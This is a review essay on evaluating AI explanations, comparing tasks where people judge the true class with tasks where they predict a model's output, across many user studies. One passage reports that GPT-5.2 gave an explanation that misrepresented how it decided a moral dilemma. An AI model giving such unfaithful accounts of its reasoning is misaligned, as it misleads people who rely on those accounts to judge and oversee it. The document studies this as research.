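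Even the 0.03 advantage may not reflect better judgement. Participants followed the label 5.3 points more often with real highlights than with random ones. If that rise was the same for right and wrong labels, the formula d(2a − 1) gives a gain of 0.053 × 0.74, or about 0.039, which would account for all of the advantage. The real highlights evidently made people more willing to accept the label, but there is no sign in these averages that they made people better at telling when it was wrong.

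The gap between participants' acceptance rates for right and wrong labels was no wider with the real heatmap than with random highlights. Each condition covered all 320 test reviews five times, so the model was right in about 87% of the judgements. Because there were only two classes, the heatmap group's accuracy and overall rate of agreement with the model imply that participants accepted about 79% of right labels and 74% of wrong ones. The same calculation for random highlights gives roughly 74% and 67%.

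The effect of random highlights is also hard to reconcile with the framework's account of how people use explanations. Guo, Ustun and Hullman assume that their imperfect decision-makers change their decisions only when they have some evidence for doing so, as they understand the task. People who agreed with the label more often because ten arbitrary words were highlighted in blue had no such evidence. The behavioural value still includes the resulting gain, because it measures any effect of showing the explanation. Researchers need a separate placebo group to find out whether the explanation's content caused the gain.

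Placebo effects do not appear in every study. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) summarises earlier experiments with "placebic" explanations, which look like reasons but carry no information. In one, they strongly increased people's agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they increased trust only when participants believed the explanation came from a person rather than a machine.

A text about a different case can serve as a placebo for a written explanation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used this design for forecasts of a household's weekly electricity consumption. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, stood in for people and had to say which of four ranges the forecast's error fell into. In all three conditions, they received the forecast, the input features and numerical measures of each feature's influence. One condition had no explanatory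 text, another had a text about that forecast, and the third had a text about a different week.

Accuracy was 45.0% without text, 47.9% with the right text and 45.8% with the wrong text, and the differences were not significant. Average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raised confidence. The evidence for this is weak, because the rise with the wrong text just missed significance (p = 0.051). The accuracy figures are also unstable. In another of their experiments, accuracy was 39.2% on the same task with the same information and the right text. That is nearly 9 points lower, a larger difference than any of the effects the placebo comparison was meant to detect.

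A good placebo also has to match the explanation it replaces. Random highlights are a fair control for a heatmap, but an explanation that shows similar reviews would need a control that shows arbitrarily chosen ones. A placebo text written for another case may itself affect readers, because an attentive reader can notice the wrong figures and become suspicious. Random highlights can fall on informative words by chance, which would make the real highlights look less useful than they are.

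Recommendation studies have the same problem. Bansal and colleagues point out that Bilgic and Mooney did not compare their book explanations with simple alternatives such as the title or the system's predicted rating. Participants might have predicted their opinions of the books just as well from those.

### Auditing how a model was trained

The true class that people try to identify can also be a fact about a model, as in an audit by Guo, Ustun and Hullman. They trained one language model on toxic internet comments and another on non-toxic ones. For each test comment, they picked one of the two models at random to continue the text. The auditor had to decide whether that model was trained on toxic comments. The state is the model's training history, the action is to flag the model or not, and the utility is accuracy. This is a true-class task because the auditor is scored against how the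 researchers trained the model.

The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features, in the hope that each corresponds to a recognisable pattern. The one in this demonstration had 8,192 features. A language model, Qwen3-14B, wrote one- or two-sentence descriptions of features based on texts in which they were highly active. Guo, Ustun and Hullman tested explanations that listed one to five of the most important features.

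No people took part. Qwen3-14B also acted as the auditor, answering "Yes" or "No" with and without the feature descriptions. This makes it easy to test many explanations, but Proposition 1 is a reason to be cautious about the results. Explanations help by making up for what the decision-maker overlooks, and a language model may not overlook the same things as a human auditor. Qwen3-14B also wrote the descriptions, so they may help it more than they would help anyone else.

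The two prompts also differ in more than the feature descriptions. In the appendix, the prompt with descriptions begins by telling Qwen3-14B that it is a "model security analyst", while the prompt without them does not, so a difference in accuracy could come from the role as well as from the features. Neither prompt mentions that half of the models were trained on toxic comments. Hullman argues that a study has to tell its participants the possible states, the actions, the scoring rule and the prior, since otherwise they may be solving a different problem from the one the researchers score. The demonstration would be much more convincing if both prompts had the same introduction and if the study added a condition with feature descriptions from an unrelated text.

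Proposition 1 may not hold for audits of this kind. Two models can write the same sentence while their internal activity differs, so an explanation based on the audited model's activity could reveal something about its training that even an ideal agent could not infer from the prompt and output.

### Estimating the ceiling for photographs and text

To calculate the benchmark, researchers have to know how probable each state is given what people see. This is simple if a case consists of three yes-or-no answers, because each combination will occur many times. But a photograph or a review usually occurs only once. If a review occurs once in the data and is fake, researchers would estimate that every review with exactly those words is fake, and the supposedly ideal agent would score 100% by memorising which reviews are fake.

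Guo, Ustun and Hullman prevent memorisation by grouping similar cases and treating each group as one signal. Their algorithm tries different numbers of groups and rejects any version whose performance on two halves of the data differs by a set tolerance or more (0.01 in both reanalyses). It keeps the best-scoring version that remains. However, grouping also discards details. If the species differ by a thin white line above the eye and the grouping ignores it, the estimated benchmark will be too low, and a good birdwatcher could beat it.

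They acknowledge this problem and say that user studies should show participants the same simplified signals. Participants in both reanalysed studies read the full reviews, so the estimated benchmarks for those tasks are not strict upper limits. The behavioural values are unaffected because they depend only on people's scores. It would also be strange to ask anyone to identify a composite of several bird photographs.

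In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead train a predictive model on the available information, treat its probabilities as the ideal agent's beliefs, and check how much the results change with different kinds of predictive model. A better predictor could always raise the benchmark, so for images and text it is safer to read any such figure as a score known to be achievable than as the highest possible score.

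### What people know that the data leave out

The benchmark R(x) covers only the recorded features, so people with private knowledge can exceed it. A doctor may have spoken to the patient, for example, and a birdwatcher may have heard the bird sing. An explanation might also help them combine this knowledge with the model's output. A doctor who sees that the model relied entirely on the X-ray knows that it did not use the patient's symptoms.

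The human-complementary value partly allows for this by including people's own answers. Guo, Ustun and Hullman assume that whatever people know will eventually show in their decisions. This assumption is optimistic for yes-or-no answers, because a doctor who is certain and one who is guessing can give the same answer. It is false for knowledge that people have but do not think to use.

Comparing the information that people and models use can also guide the design of explanations. Guo, Wu and colleagues adapted SHAP, a common method that divides a prediction among the input features, to emphasise information that people's own decisions had not used. In an online experiment, people who saw the adapted version together with ordinary SHAP reduced their errors more than people who saw ordinary SHAP alone or no explanation. They also had more to look at than either of the other groups, so a placebo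 version of the added display could check whether its information caused the larger reduction.

### Which mistakes matter, and how often they occur

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. In one of Guo, Ustun and Hullman's medical examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if the patient is healthy, while no biopsy scores a small fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, the doctor should order a biopsy whenever the probability of disease is at least 10%. An explanation that correctly raises the doctor's estimate from 30% to 60% has no value, because the doctor would have ordered the biopsy anyway. In a study that scores the diagnosis by accuracy, the same explanation would change the doctor's answer from "healthy" to "diseased" and could be given full credit for a correct diagnosis.

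If the right weights are unclear, researchers can calculate the theoretical value at every decision threshold and report the lowest. This shows whether the information in the cases would be useful at any threshold. It does not show whether a behavioural result would hold at other thresholds, because participants might have answered differently if the stakes had been different.

Payment can unintentionally change what participants aim for. Bansal and colleagues paid 5 cents for each correctly judged review, plus 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. A participant who expected to finish just short of 90% could have had good reason to gamble on overruling the model, even if that lowered their expected accuracy. The researchers then compared the groups by average accuracy, which is not quite what they had paid participants to maximise.

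The behavioural value also depends on the mix of cases. In another experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, the same two language models judged whether forecasts were reliable. The explanatory text raised their accuracy on ordinary forecasts from 95.0% to 98.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. It lowered their accuracy from 30.0% to 15.0% on forecasts made from falsified consumption data, which they should have called unreliable. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the text improves average accuracy if fewer than about 18% of forecasts use falsified data, and reduces it above that share. The behavioural value is about −0.06 when half the forecasts use falsified data, as in the experiment. It is about +0.02 when only one in twenty does, although the text still halves the models' chance of identifying that forecast as unreliable.

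## The two tasks compared when the model is right and when it is wrong

The share of cases the model gets wrong also limits how much scores on a true-class task and a simulation task can differ, because the same answer can be scored differently only in those cases.

### One answer scored in two ways

Suppose participants give one answer per case, and researchers score it against the true class and again against the model's prediction. Let a be the model's accuracy on the test cases, and let c be the share of correctly classified cases on which participants pick the correct class. On the cases the model gets wrong, let t be the share of answers that name the true class and s the share that name the model's class. Then

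- true-class score = a·c + (1 − a)·t
- simulation score = a·c + (1 − a)·s

The first term is the same in both lines, so

true-class score − simulation score = (1 − a)(t − s).

In Bogani and colleagues' sparrow task, 1 − a = 0.2. A birdwatcher who knows every bird in the task has t = 1 and s = 0, and so scores 100% on the true class and 80% on simulation, a difference of 0.2. Someone who reproduces the model's output perfectly scores 80% on the true class and 100% on simulation.

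Because t and s can't add up to more than 1, the two scores differ by at most 1 − a. If the model is 95% accurate, even a perfect birdwatcher and a perfect imitator of the model will differ by only five points on either score. A study that uses an accurate model and an ordinary sample of cases will therefore get nearly the same result from both scores, whatever its participants have learned.

If there are only two classes and the model is wrong, every answer is either the true class or the model's class, so s = 1 − t. An explanation that makes participants match the model's errors more often therefore lowers their true-class score on those cases by the same amount. With more classes, an explanation can raise both t and s by helping participants rule out classes that are neither the true class nor the model's prediction.

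The formula applies only when researchers score the same answer twice. If they ask two separate questions, people may answer them differently even when the model is right. In that case c differs between the questions, so the difference between the scores has a second term, a times the difference in c.

### Hiding the prediction and balancing the cases

Participants who can see the model's prediction can score 100% in a simulation task by copying it, which leaves nothing for an explanation to improve. In a true-class task, copying gives only the model's accuracy, a, so researchers can show the prediction and still measure whether an explanation helps.

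Scoring advised decisions against the model's label does not turn them into a simulation test, because participants could read the label. The 78.7% agreement in Lai and Tan's heatmap group measures how often people went along with the label, not whether they could have predicted it.

An explanation can also reveal a hidden prediction. Hase and Bansal give the example of LIME, which displays an estimated probability for the predicted class and so almost gives the output away. They therefore explained one set of cases and tested people on another. Their forward test had four stages:

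1. Participants studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions.
2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They returned to the same 16 examples, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the output for the same new cases again.

The improvement between the second and fourth stages is the estimated effect of the explanations. In the counterfactual test, participants predicted the outputs for altered cases twice, once without an explanation of the original prediction and once with one.

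In the forward test, half of the cases were ones the model had got wrong. To see why this matters, consider a participant who knows nothing about the model but names the true class with probability k on every case. With two classes, this participant's simulation score is

a·k + (1 − a)(1 − k).

Hase and Bansal used a model that classified film reviews with 81% accuracy and another that classified people by income with 83% accuracy. On an unbalanced sample, someone who knew every true label could score 81% and 83% without knowing anything about the models. On a balanced test, a = 0.5 and the expression equals 0.5 for every value of k, so knowing the true class gives no advantage. Participants averaged 63% and 71% on the balanced tests before they saw explanations.

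A balanced test gives only partial protection, because the cases a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. Suppose someone names the true class on 90% of the cases the model gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. On a balanced test, that person would match the model on 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 65% of cases without knowing anything about the model. Testing people on the same cases before and after they see the explanations largely corrects for this, because their prior knowledge contributes to both scores.

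The tests involved 32 students, who gave 2,166 responses about five kinds of explanation. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8. Prototype explanations raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. No other result was statistically significant, including those for a display that combined several kinds of explanation.

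Even the two positive results are weak evidence. Hase and Bansal report 20 such comparisons, broken down by type of data and type of test, and about one would reach significance by chance if no explanation had any effect. The forward test could also make an explanation look ineffective when people had understood it and then forgotten it. Some participants said they had trouble remembering what they had learned from the examples, which they couldn't consult during that test.

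### Asking both questions about the same birds

Kim and colleagues asked the same participants both questions. Their HIVE project consisted of 19 studies with 50 online participants each and covered four kinds of explanation. GradCAM computes a heatmap for an existing classifier. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image, so its heatmaps show the evidence it uses. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with prototypes.

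Participants judged photographs of birds and, in some of the heatmap studies, everyday images. They never saw the name of the predicted class, which kept them from relying on what they knew about birds or household objects. Without class names, participants who saw no explanations would have had no basis for their answers, so Kim and colleagues compared the scores with random guessing.

The project used three tasks. In the agreement task, participants saw the explanation for one prediction and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right. In the distinction task, a true-class task, they saw explanations for four candidate classes but not the model's prediction, and picked the class they thought was correct. In the output-prediction task, which is forward simulation, they picked the class they thought the model had predicted.

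The agreement task shows how readily people accept explained predictions. These are the results for birds:

| Explanation | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right |
|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Participants accepted more than half of the wrong predictions with every kind of explanation, and with GradCAM they accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Adding three example photographs of the predicted class made them more accurate overall, but they still accepted 63.2% of the wrong predictions explained by GradCAM.

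Participants did both the distinction and output-prediction tasks for the two kinds of heatmap. Guessing among the four classes would give 25% in every cell below.

| Heatmap and photographs | Model right: picked true class | Model right: picked model's class | Model wrong: picked true class | Model wrong: picked model's class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 71.2% | 69.2% | 26.4% | 53.6% |
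| BagNet, birds | 45.6% | 50.4% | 32.0% | 30.0% |
| GradCAM, everyday images | 51.2% | 48.0% | 30.0% | 35.6% |

When the model misclassified a bird, GradCAM helped people identify the model's prediction, but they found the true species barely more often than they would have by guessing. A likely explanation is that the researchers put all four heatmaps on a common colour scale to preserve differences in intensity, so the predicted class would tend to have the strongest colours. Strong colours are then evidence of the model's prediction, which is the true species only when the model is right. The 71.2% in the first row may therefore owe more to people's ability to spot the model's prediction than to anything they learned about the bird.

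If the model misclassified half of the birds, the GradCAM scores would average 48.8% for the true class and 61.4% for the model's class, a difference of −12.6 points. The misclassified birds contribute −13.6 points to this difference, and the correctly classified birds contribute +1.0 because participants answered the two questions slightly differently when the model was right. The classifier used with GradCAM was 81.0% accurate on the full set of test photographs. At that accuracy, the scores would be about 62.7% and 66.2%, only 3.5 points apart.

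It is unclear how far participants distinguished the two questions. On misclassified birds, the two figures for GradCAM add up to 80%. Participants would have produced the same percentages if they had given the same answer to both questions and chosen one of the other two species for the remaining 20% of birds. The results show which class the heatmaps led people to, but not whether people could distinguish the model's prediction from the bird's true species.

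The gap between the tasks was also much smaller outside this one condition. It was 5.6 points on misclassified everyday images, and 2 points in the other direction with BagNet on birds. BagNet always predicts the class with the most activated heatmap, so participants only had to find that heatmap. They found it for barely half of the photographs the model classified correctly and for 30.0% of those it misclassified, presumably because the four heatmaps looked alike.

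For the two prototype models, Kim and colleagues ran the distinction task only on birds that the model had classified correctly. Participants scored 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree. Because the true class and the model's prediction always matched, those scores could reflect success at either task.

Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they said a model without explanations would have to be 6.2 points more accurate for them to switch to it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

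### A pilot that scored one answer twice

Tomczyk and colleagues adapted the HIVE tasks for a pilot study of their bird classifier, IsoPartFormer, which bases its predictions only on the parts and pairs of parts shown in its explanations. They compared its explanations with Grad-CAM heatmaps and with those of two other classifiers, ProtoViT and PDiscoFormer, which explain predictions by prototypes or parts. In the distinction task, each of the 33 participants did three trials per method (99 in total for each method). In each trial, they saw explanations for four species and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. The instructions included a warning that the model could be wrong.

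The researchers then scored the same answers against the model's predictions and called the result simulatability. The formula describes this situation. In the next table, the counts in the first two columns are calculated from the published percentages, and the s column from the simulation score.

| Method | Model right: picked correct species | Model wrong: picked true species (t) | Model wrong: picked model's species (s) | True-class score | Simulation score |
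|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 28 of 49 | 15 of 50 | 23 of 50 | 43.4% | 51.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 24 of 49 | 16 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 40.4% | 38.4% |
| ProtoViT | 27 of 50 | 12 of 49 | 19 of 49 | 39.4% | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 15 of 50 | 10 of 49 | 18 of 49 | 25.3% | 33.3% |

For IsoPartFormer, 1 − a is 50/99, t is 0.30 and s is 0.46. The formula gives 50/99 × (0.30 − 0.46) = −0.081, which matches the difference between 43.4% and 51.5%. This match confirms that the published figures are consistent with one another, but it is not an independent test of the formula because s comes from the simulation score.

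Grad-CAM ranks second when people predict the true class and third when they predict the model's output (simulation), while ProtoViT ranks third and then second. The order changes because of the cases the model got wrong. In those cases, people shown Grad-CAM chose the true species slightly more often than the one the model predicted, while people shown ProtoViT chose the model's prediction more often.

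However, the true-class scores of Grad-CAM and ProtoViT differ by only one answer out of 99, and the 95% interval for IsoPartFormer's true-class score (33% to 53%) includes both. Only IsoPartFormer's advantage over PDiscoFormer was statistically significant (p = 0.02), without a correction for multiple comparisons. Tomczyk and colleagues tested the differences in true-class scores but not in simulation scores. They describe the study as a pilot and say a larger one is under way.

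A more basic problem is that participants were trying to name the true species, not predict the model's output. Tomczyk and colleagues conclude that people anticipated IsoPartFormer's decisions most often, but a participant who picked the model's wrong species had made a mistake. On 23 of the 50 photographs that IsoPartFormer got wrong, its explanations led people to the same mistake. This could mean that the explanations conveyed the model's reasoning well or made its wrong answers convincing.

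Asking separately about the model's answer and the true class would help to distinguish what people believe about each. Someone might think, "The model seems to favour species B, but this looks like A to me," and could then answer both questions correctly. If they can give only one answer, they lose a point on one of the two scores. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a study of written explanations published in January 2026, avoids this problem. It tells participants to predict the robot's answer and not to give their own belief about the correct one.

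The pilot also included a much larger share of model errors than people would see in practice. IsoPartFormer's main version is 91.9% accurate on the full set of bird photographs. At that accuracy, with the same values of c, t and s, the true-class score would be about 54.9% and the simulation score about 56.2%, so the gap would shrink from eight points to about 1.3.

The agreement task produced yet another ranking. Averaging the rates at which people accepted right predictions and rejected wrong ones gives 64.6% for Grad-CAM, 54.7% for ProtoViT, 53.4% for IsoPartFormer and 50.8% for PDiscoFormer. The same average for Grad-CAM on birds in HIVE is only 52.6%. When the model was wrong, participants shown Grad-CAM heatmaps picked the model's species 53.6% of the time in HIVE, compared with 28% in the pilot. This may be partly because only HIVE's participants were asked for the model's prediction.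 The classifiers and photographs may also have differed. Whatever the reasons, the explanation method alone does not determine which of the two scores will be higher.

### Food decisions with right and wrong advice

Buçinca and colleagues compared the two tasks in separate experiments with the same 24 photographs of food. They simulated the AI and set it to be wrong on six of the photographs. Participants who received explanations saw four photographs of similar meals in one half of the session and a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised in the other.

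| | Similar photographs | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation study: predicted the AI's answer | 64% | 64% |
| Simulation study: the same, when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Simulation study: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Decision study: correct when the advice was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decision study: correct when the advice was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Decision study: trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |

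In the simulation study, neither explanation had a clear performance advantage. In the decision study, people who received wrong advice were 15 points more accurate with similar photographs than with ingredients, a statistically significant difference. The photographs could make a mistake easy to see. For example, when the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, participants could compare the plate with the pictures of fries.

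In overall accuracy, though, the two kinds of explanation did not differ significantly in either study, so reporting only that measure would have made the two tasks seem to give the same result. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the photographs, a gap of 15 points on its errors adds less than four points to the overall difference, and the ingredient list's advantage when the advice is right offsets some of that. Weighting the figures by the AI's accuracy gives about 74% for the photographs and 73% for the ingredients. If half of the advice had been wrong, the same figures would give 70.5% and 64.5%.

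In the simulation study, people trusted the AI more when it showed similar photographs, and 62% preferred that version. In the decision study, they trusted it more when it listed ingredients, and 63% preferred that version, although it made them less able to correct the AI's errors. Hase and Bansal likewise found no evidence that people's ratings of explanations predicted whether they would answer simulation questions correctly.

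The simulation scores are low, considering that the participants had been told the true fat content and could have worked out the correct answer to every question. Someone who always predicted that the AI would be right would have scored 75%, though they would have anticipated none of its errors. The participants anticipated about 40% of the errors but scored lower overall because they often expected mistakes where the AI made none. Their overall score and their score on the errors imply that they matched the AI on only about 72% of the cases it got right. Because the true answers were available and three quarters of the AI's answers were correct, this test lacked the balance that Hase and Bansal recommend.

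Random assignment within each study supports comparisons between its explanations, but it doesn't establish that the task alone caused the differences between the studies. The studies used separate samples, with 183 people in the analysis of the simulation study and 102 in that of the decision study, only 65 of whom saw explanations. The pay differed, and the explanations in the decision study also included the AI's recommendation. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with an almost identical set-up and obtained the same main results, which makes chance a less likely cause.

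They attribute the reversal to mental effort. People have to study an explanation to predict an AI's answer from it, but they can make a decision without studying it. Participants in the simulation study found the ingredient lists more demanding, and may have preferred the photographs for that reason. In the decision study, people who found the lists too demanding could accept the AI's advice.

A small follow-up fits this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the food decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar photographs, as in the simulation study. Thinking aloud may have made them examine the explanations more closely. But they also came from a different population, and the group is too small to be conclusive.

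*How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of heatmap studies, uses the difference between these tasks as a major criterion for sorting results. It separates tasks that direct people's attention to the image from those that direct it to the AI, because the two kinds can produce different outcomes.

### Simulating a price and then estimating it

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) gave both tasks to the same people instead of using separate samples. Participants predicted a model's output and then made their own estimate. In the first experiment, 1,250 participants judged the prices of flats in New York. The model was a linear regression, which adds up a fixed amount for each feature of a flat, such as $350,000 for every bathroom.

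One group had no model. The other four saw the same flats and predictions, but the model was presented differently to each group. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw the amount attached to each feature or saw the model as a black box. After ten practice flats, they judged 12 new ones. For each flat, they first guessed what the model would predict, which was the simulation task. They then saw its prediction, which they could use as advice when estimating the sale price.

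Prices are numbers, so the score-difference formula does not apply directly, but the model's error limits the difference here too. If a participant's single estimate is scored against both the sale price and the model's prediction, the two errors can differ by at most the model's own error, such as $50,000 for a model that is $50,000 off. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues collected two separate estimates, so participants could predict the model's mistake and then correct it.

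People who saw the workings of the two-feature model predicted its output best. But on ordinary flats, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature black box, even though following the model more closely would have made them more accurate. Their estimates of the sale price were not meaningfully better. All four groups with a model did better than the group without one, but worse than the model on its own.

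This may be because all participants had already seen the model's prediction when they made their estimates, so being able to calculate it gave them no further advantage. Understanding the model could still have helped them recognise when it was wrong.

The last two flats tested this. Both had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model overvalued them because it added the full amount for every bathroom. People who saw the model's workings had the information to spot the problem, but they made worse estimates for the one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms than people who saw a black box. For an invented one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms, they also stayed closer to the model's overestimate than the black-box group did. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, produced much the same results.

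People who saw the workings of the eight-feature model were worse at predicting its output than any other group, including those who saw no workings. So showing people how a model works does not always help them predict its output. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the flats.

Two further experiments support the idea that people overlooked the unusual features. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before learning there was a model. When they later saw its workings, they corrected its mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. But the order of the flats also changed, so the early estimates may not be the only reason. The fourth experiment tested the idea more directly by adding a note that pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. Without the note, people who saw the model's workings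 were again less likely to correct its errors, but adding it almost eliminated this disadvantage.

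## Which task should count as the measure of an explanation

In the flat-pricing experiments, showing people how a two-feature model worked helped them predict its output but did not meaningfully improve their own price estimates. There is an argument for using either task as the measure of an explanation, depending on what the explanation is for.

### The argument for true-class tasks

1. The purpose of explaining a model is to help people make better decisions.
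2. A true-class task scores people's decisions.
3. A true-class task therefore measures what matters about an explanation.

One objection is that some people want an explanation for other reasons. A rejected loan applicant may want to know why the model refused them, and an auditor may want to know whether the model breaks the law. Supporters can reply that these people also make decisions, such as whether to appeal or flag the model, and that researchers can score those too. This reply works, but it narrows the gap between the two tasks, because the right answer is then a fact about the model and people have to understand the model to find it.

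The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when language models explain their own answers, researchers should also ask whether the explanations help people make informed decisions and act on them. It still requires an explanation to be faithful, meaning true to how the model reached its output, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

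The faithfulness requirement matters because an unfaithful explanation can raise people's accuracy, as the sentence about avocados did in the nutrition experiments. This does no harm to someone choosing a meal, but faithfulness is important when people use the explanation to judge the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves suggest that a language model could present the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check that evidence against the patient, whether or not it influenced the model's output. But it would be dangerous for the doctor to conclude from a sound argument that the model will also be right about the next patient.

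Conversely, a faithful explanation can leave accuracy unchanged if people already accept the model's correct answer or know the answer themselves. A heatmap over a sparrow's striped chest adds nothing for a birdwatcher who looked at the chest first. Supporters of true-class tasks can rightly reply that a score of zero is correct because the explanation was worth nothing to that birdwatcher. But the score applies only to that combination of explanation, model, person and photograph, and a beginner might have learned something from the same heatmap.

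### The argument for simulation tasks

1. An explanation is an account of how a model works.
2. People who understand how a model works can predict what it will do.
3. A simulation task therefore measures whether an explanation has given people the understanding it is supposed to provide.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, base a test on this argument. They asked 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, questions with two possible answers, such as whether a described patient had heart disease. Each model also explained its answer. Other language models then predicted its answer to a similar question, such as one about a patient who differed in one or two features. The researchers used 7,000 such question pairs and, like Gajos and Mamykina, scored improvement as a share of the largest possible improvement. Explanations raised prediction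 accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model explained, which was between 11% and 37% of that maximum.

Simulation can also expose failures that no true-class task could detect. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The dilemma has no true class, but the explanation was clearly misleading about what the model would do. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictor models made the wrong prediction after reading it. For the ten models with published figures, between 6% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading.

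One objection to simulation is that it makes people study an explanation more closely than they would at work. Buçinca and colleagues explain their contrasting results this way. Supporters can reply that simulation tests what an explanation can convey to someone who pays attention, and if careful readers learn nothing about the model from it, hurried ones probably won't either. But an explanation that helps careful readers may still not help in ordinary use.

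Another objection is that people can predict a model well by knowing the task and guessing that the model is right. Balanced cases and a comparison without the explanation reduce this problem, but readers can still learn about the task from the explanation itself. A text about why a patient probably has heart disease teaches readers something about heart disease, which helps them predict any competent model.

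Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap and the replacements closed 31.7%. Across five model families, replacements produced 88% to 95% of the original gain. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports a similar pattern for reading-comprehension questions, where step-by-step reasoning by the model Llama improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by an average of 18.2 points.

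Most of the gain in these simulation tests therefore did not require the model's own explanation. The remainder, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points in Mayne and colleagues' comparison, is better evidence that a model's explanation contains something specific to that model. This figure may be an underestimate, because two models that give the same answer may have reached it in the same way, in which case one explanation would describe both.

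### Understanding the task, the model and its errors

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, argue that "understanding" has several meanings in this research. They reviewed 32 studies that measured it through people's behaviour and found that every measure concerned at least one of three things:

- the task, meaning which true class belongs to each case
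- the model, meaning which prediction it makes for each case
- the model's errors, meaning the cases where its prediction differs from the true class.

People in different roles need to understand different things. Doctors, judges and loan officers mainly need to understand the task. Defendants and loan applicants may care more about the model and its errors, because they may want to appeal. Developers look for errors to fix, and auditors check whether the model and its errors comply with the law. The premise that explanations exist to improve decisions therefore fits doctors, while auditors are better served by the premise that explanations exist to show how a model works.

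Chen and colleagues also ask when an explanation can improve each kind of understanding. Their answer depends on intuition, by which they mean any knowledge or belief about the task that a person brings to it, such as the belief that older people are less likely to reoffend. The argument runs as follows:

1. Explanation methods usually compute an explanation from the model alone.
2. The model's label is already the best prediction it can make for the case.
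3. For someone who has seen the label, the explanation therefore contains no additional evidence about the true class that could be used without knowledge of the task.
4. A person with no such knowledge can't find fault with the label and does best to follow it.
5. Such a person therefore can't outperform the model, with or without an explanation.

When the label is hidden, this person can still learn about the model from the explanation. Chen and colleagues imagine an alien who knows no human language and sorts texts by topic. If an explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of characters with the sports category. But the alien can't judge whether the association makes sense, so the highlight doesn't help the alien spot errors.

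Neither Guo, Ustun and Hullman's ideal agent nor the alien gains anything from an explanation, because the ideal agent already knows how cases relate to true classes and the alien knows nothing about them. People with partial knowledge can benefit, and Chen and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. An explanation can activate knowledge people already have, for example by showing that a model used an irrelevant feature or treated education as a sign that someone will reoffend. It can also give people new knowledge, as when readers of hotel reviews work out why people who make up a stay tend to write "Chicago".

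Chen and colleagues' "Chicago" example shows a weakness in relying on intuition. Someone who thinks the word is irrelevant will distrust a prediction based on it, but in those reviews it is a useful clue. Encouraging people to use that intuition would make them reject correct advice. Telling them an error rate could prevent this mistake. For instance, Chen and colleagues suggest telling people that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. Calculating this rate requires the true classes of past cases, so the limit on explanations computed from the model alone does not apply.

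To test the role of intuition, the researchers asked 242 people whether individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave a person's age and level of education, along with a simulated AI's prediction that highlighted one of the two features. Every profile described either a young person with a master's degree or an older person who had left education after middle school. Seventy participants believed both that education matters more than age and that income rises with age and education. The table shows how often these participants agreed with the AI.

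| AI's prediction | Highlighted feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| High income for the more educated, low for the less educated | Education | 90.71% |
| The same | Age | 83.57% |
| Low income for the more educated, high for the less educated | Age | 25.00% |
| The same | Education | 22.14% |

The predictions in the first two rows are identical, so the statistically significant difference of 7 points comes from the highlighted feature. Reversing the prediction while highlighting the same feature lowered agreement by 59 to 69 points, so these participants seem to have relied mostly on their own view of who earns more.

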